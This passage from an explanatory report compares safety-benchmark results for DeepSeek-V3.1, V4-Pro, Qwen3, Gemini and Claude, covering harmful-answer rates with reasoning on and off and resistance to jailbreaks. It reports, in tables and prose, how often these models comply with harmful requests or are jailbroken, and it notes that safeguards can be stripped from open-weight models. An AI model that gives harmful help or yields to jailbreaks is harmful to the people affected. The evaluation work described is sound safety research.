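FlagEval found little difference between V3.1's two modes on direct requests. The same test included three other models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and they behaved very differently from one another:

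| Model | Direct, without reasoning | Direct, with reasoning | Jailbreaks, without reasoning | Jailbreaks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |

Reasoning made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe on direct requests but much harder to jailbreak. Ying's team found the same combination when it compared the original R1 with V3. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, reasoning more than doubled the harmful rate on direct requests. The FlagEval team says Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that reasoning clearly made safer, but its results with and without reasoning differ by only two of the 120 direct requests.

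So some models do have a safety gap between their two modes, and V3.1's result may not hold for other models. Alibaba later replaced Qwen3-235B's two modes with separate "2507" models, which scored 10.0% without reasoning and 9.2% with it. That gap closed because the reasoning model became much safer. V3-0324 and R1-0528 both scored about 30%.

Other studies of Qwen3 mostly agree that reasoning adds risk. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* describes a test of three sizes of the model on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with a version of Llama Guard as the judge. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports these rates of harmful answers:

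| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

All three increases are more than two standard errors wide. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that reasoning can amplify safety risks.

*SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion), but reduced it in mid-sized models. The result for the largest model agrees with FlagEval's, but the result for mid-sized models seems to conflict with the table above, perhaps because the SafeRBench team also scored how easily someone could act on a response. The two teams also used different prompts.

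One reason the choice of mode might make little difference is that reasoning doesn't always change the model's decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often decide early in their reasoning whether to refuse or comply. If V3.1 does this, the rest of its reasoning would mostly affect how well it answers, and its two modes would refuse about equally often.

V3.1's non-reasoning mode is also more like its reasoning mode than the name suggests. On the *New York Times* puzzle game Connections, FlagEval found that V3-0324 solved 5.6% of the puzzles, R1-0528 solved 50.0%, and V3.1 solved 45.2% with its reasoning mode off. FlagEval noticed that models with reasoning switched off often work through long lists of possibilities in the answer itself. V3.1 may not do this with harmful requests, but turning reasoning mode off doesn't guarantee that it stops reasoning.

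Comparing V3.1's two modes also can't detect harm that reasoning training did to both. If that training weakened refusals in the model's shared weights, V3.1 would be less safe in either mode. Its harmful rates, 28.3% and 26.7%, are both close to R1-0528's 30.0%, which is consistent with such harm. But the rates would also be similar if reasoning training did no harm and DeepSeek gave all these models too little safety training.

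V3.1 may give less useful help than R1-0528 when it complies, even though its overall score is only slightly better. In the FlagEval team's analysis of responses to the direct requests, 19.2% of V3.1's responses with reasoning gave detailed help, compared with 31.9% of R1-0528's. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors.

### DeepSeek-V4

Recent tests suggest that DeepSeek has improved its models' refusal of direct harmful requests more than their resistance to jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request tested but could still be jailbroken.

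A test by the cloud company Ubicloud was less favourable to V4-Pro on direct requests. V4-Pro refused fewer HarmBench requests than the other three models tested, which refused 96–99%. It also averaged 78.9 across five safety benchmarks, compared with 93.6 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model with public weights. A perfect refusal rate on one set of prompts therefore does not show that V4-Pro refuses harmful requests in general.

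Other Chinese developers may have made more progress against jailbreaks. CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether, and this applies to every version of R1 and V3.

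The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek as a company an F overall, down from a D in winter 2025, and a D− for current harms. These grades also cover matters such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, so they do not measure how often its models give harmful answers.

V4 could also be used to compare safety across reasoning levels within one model, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 only at the maximum reasoning setting and reported on its capabilities and cost.
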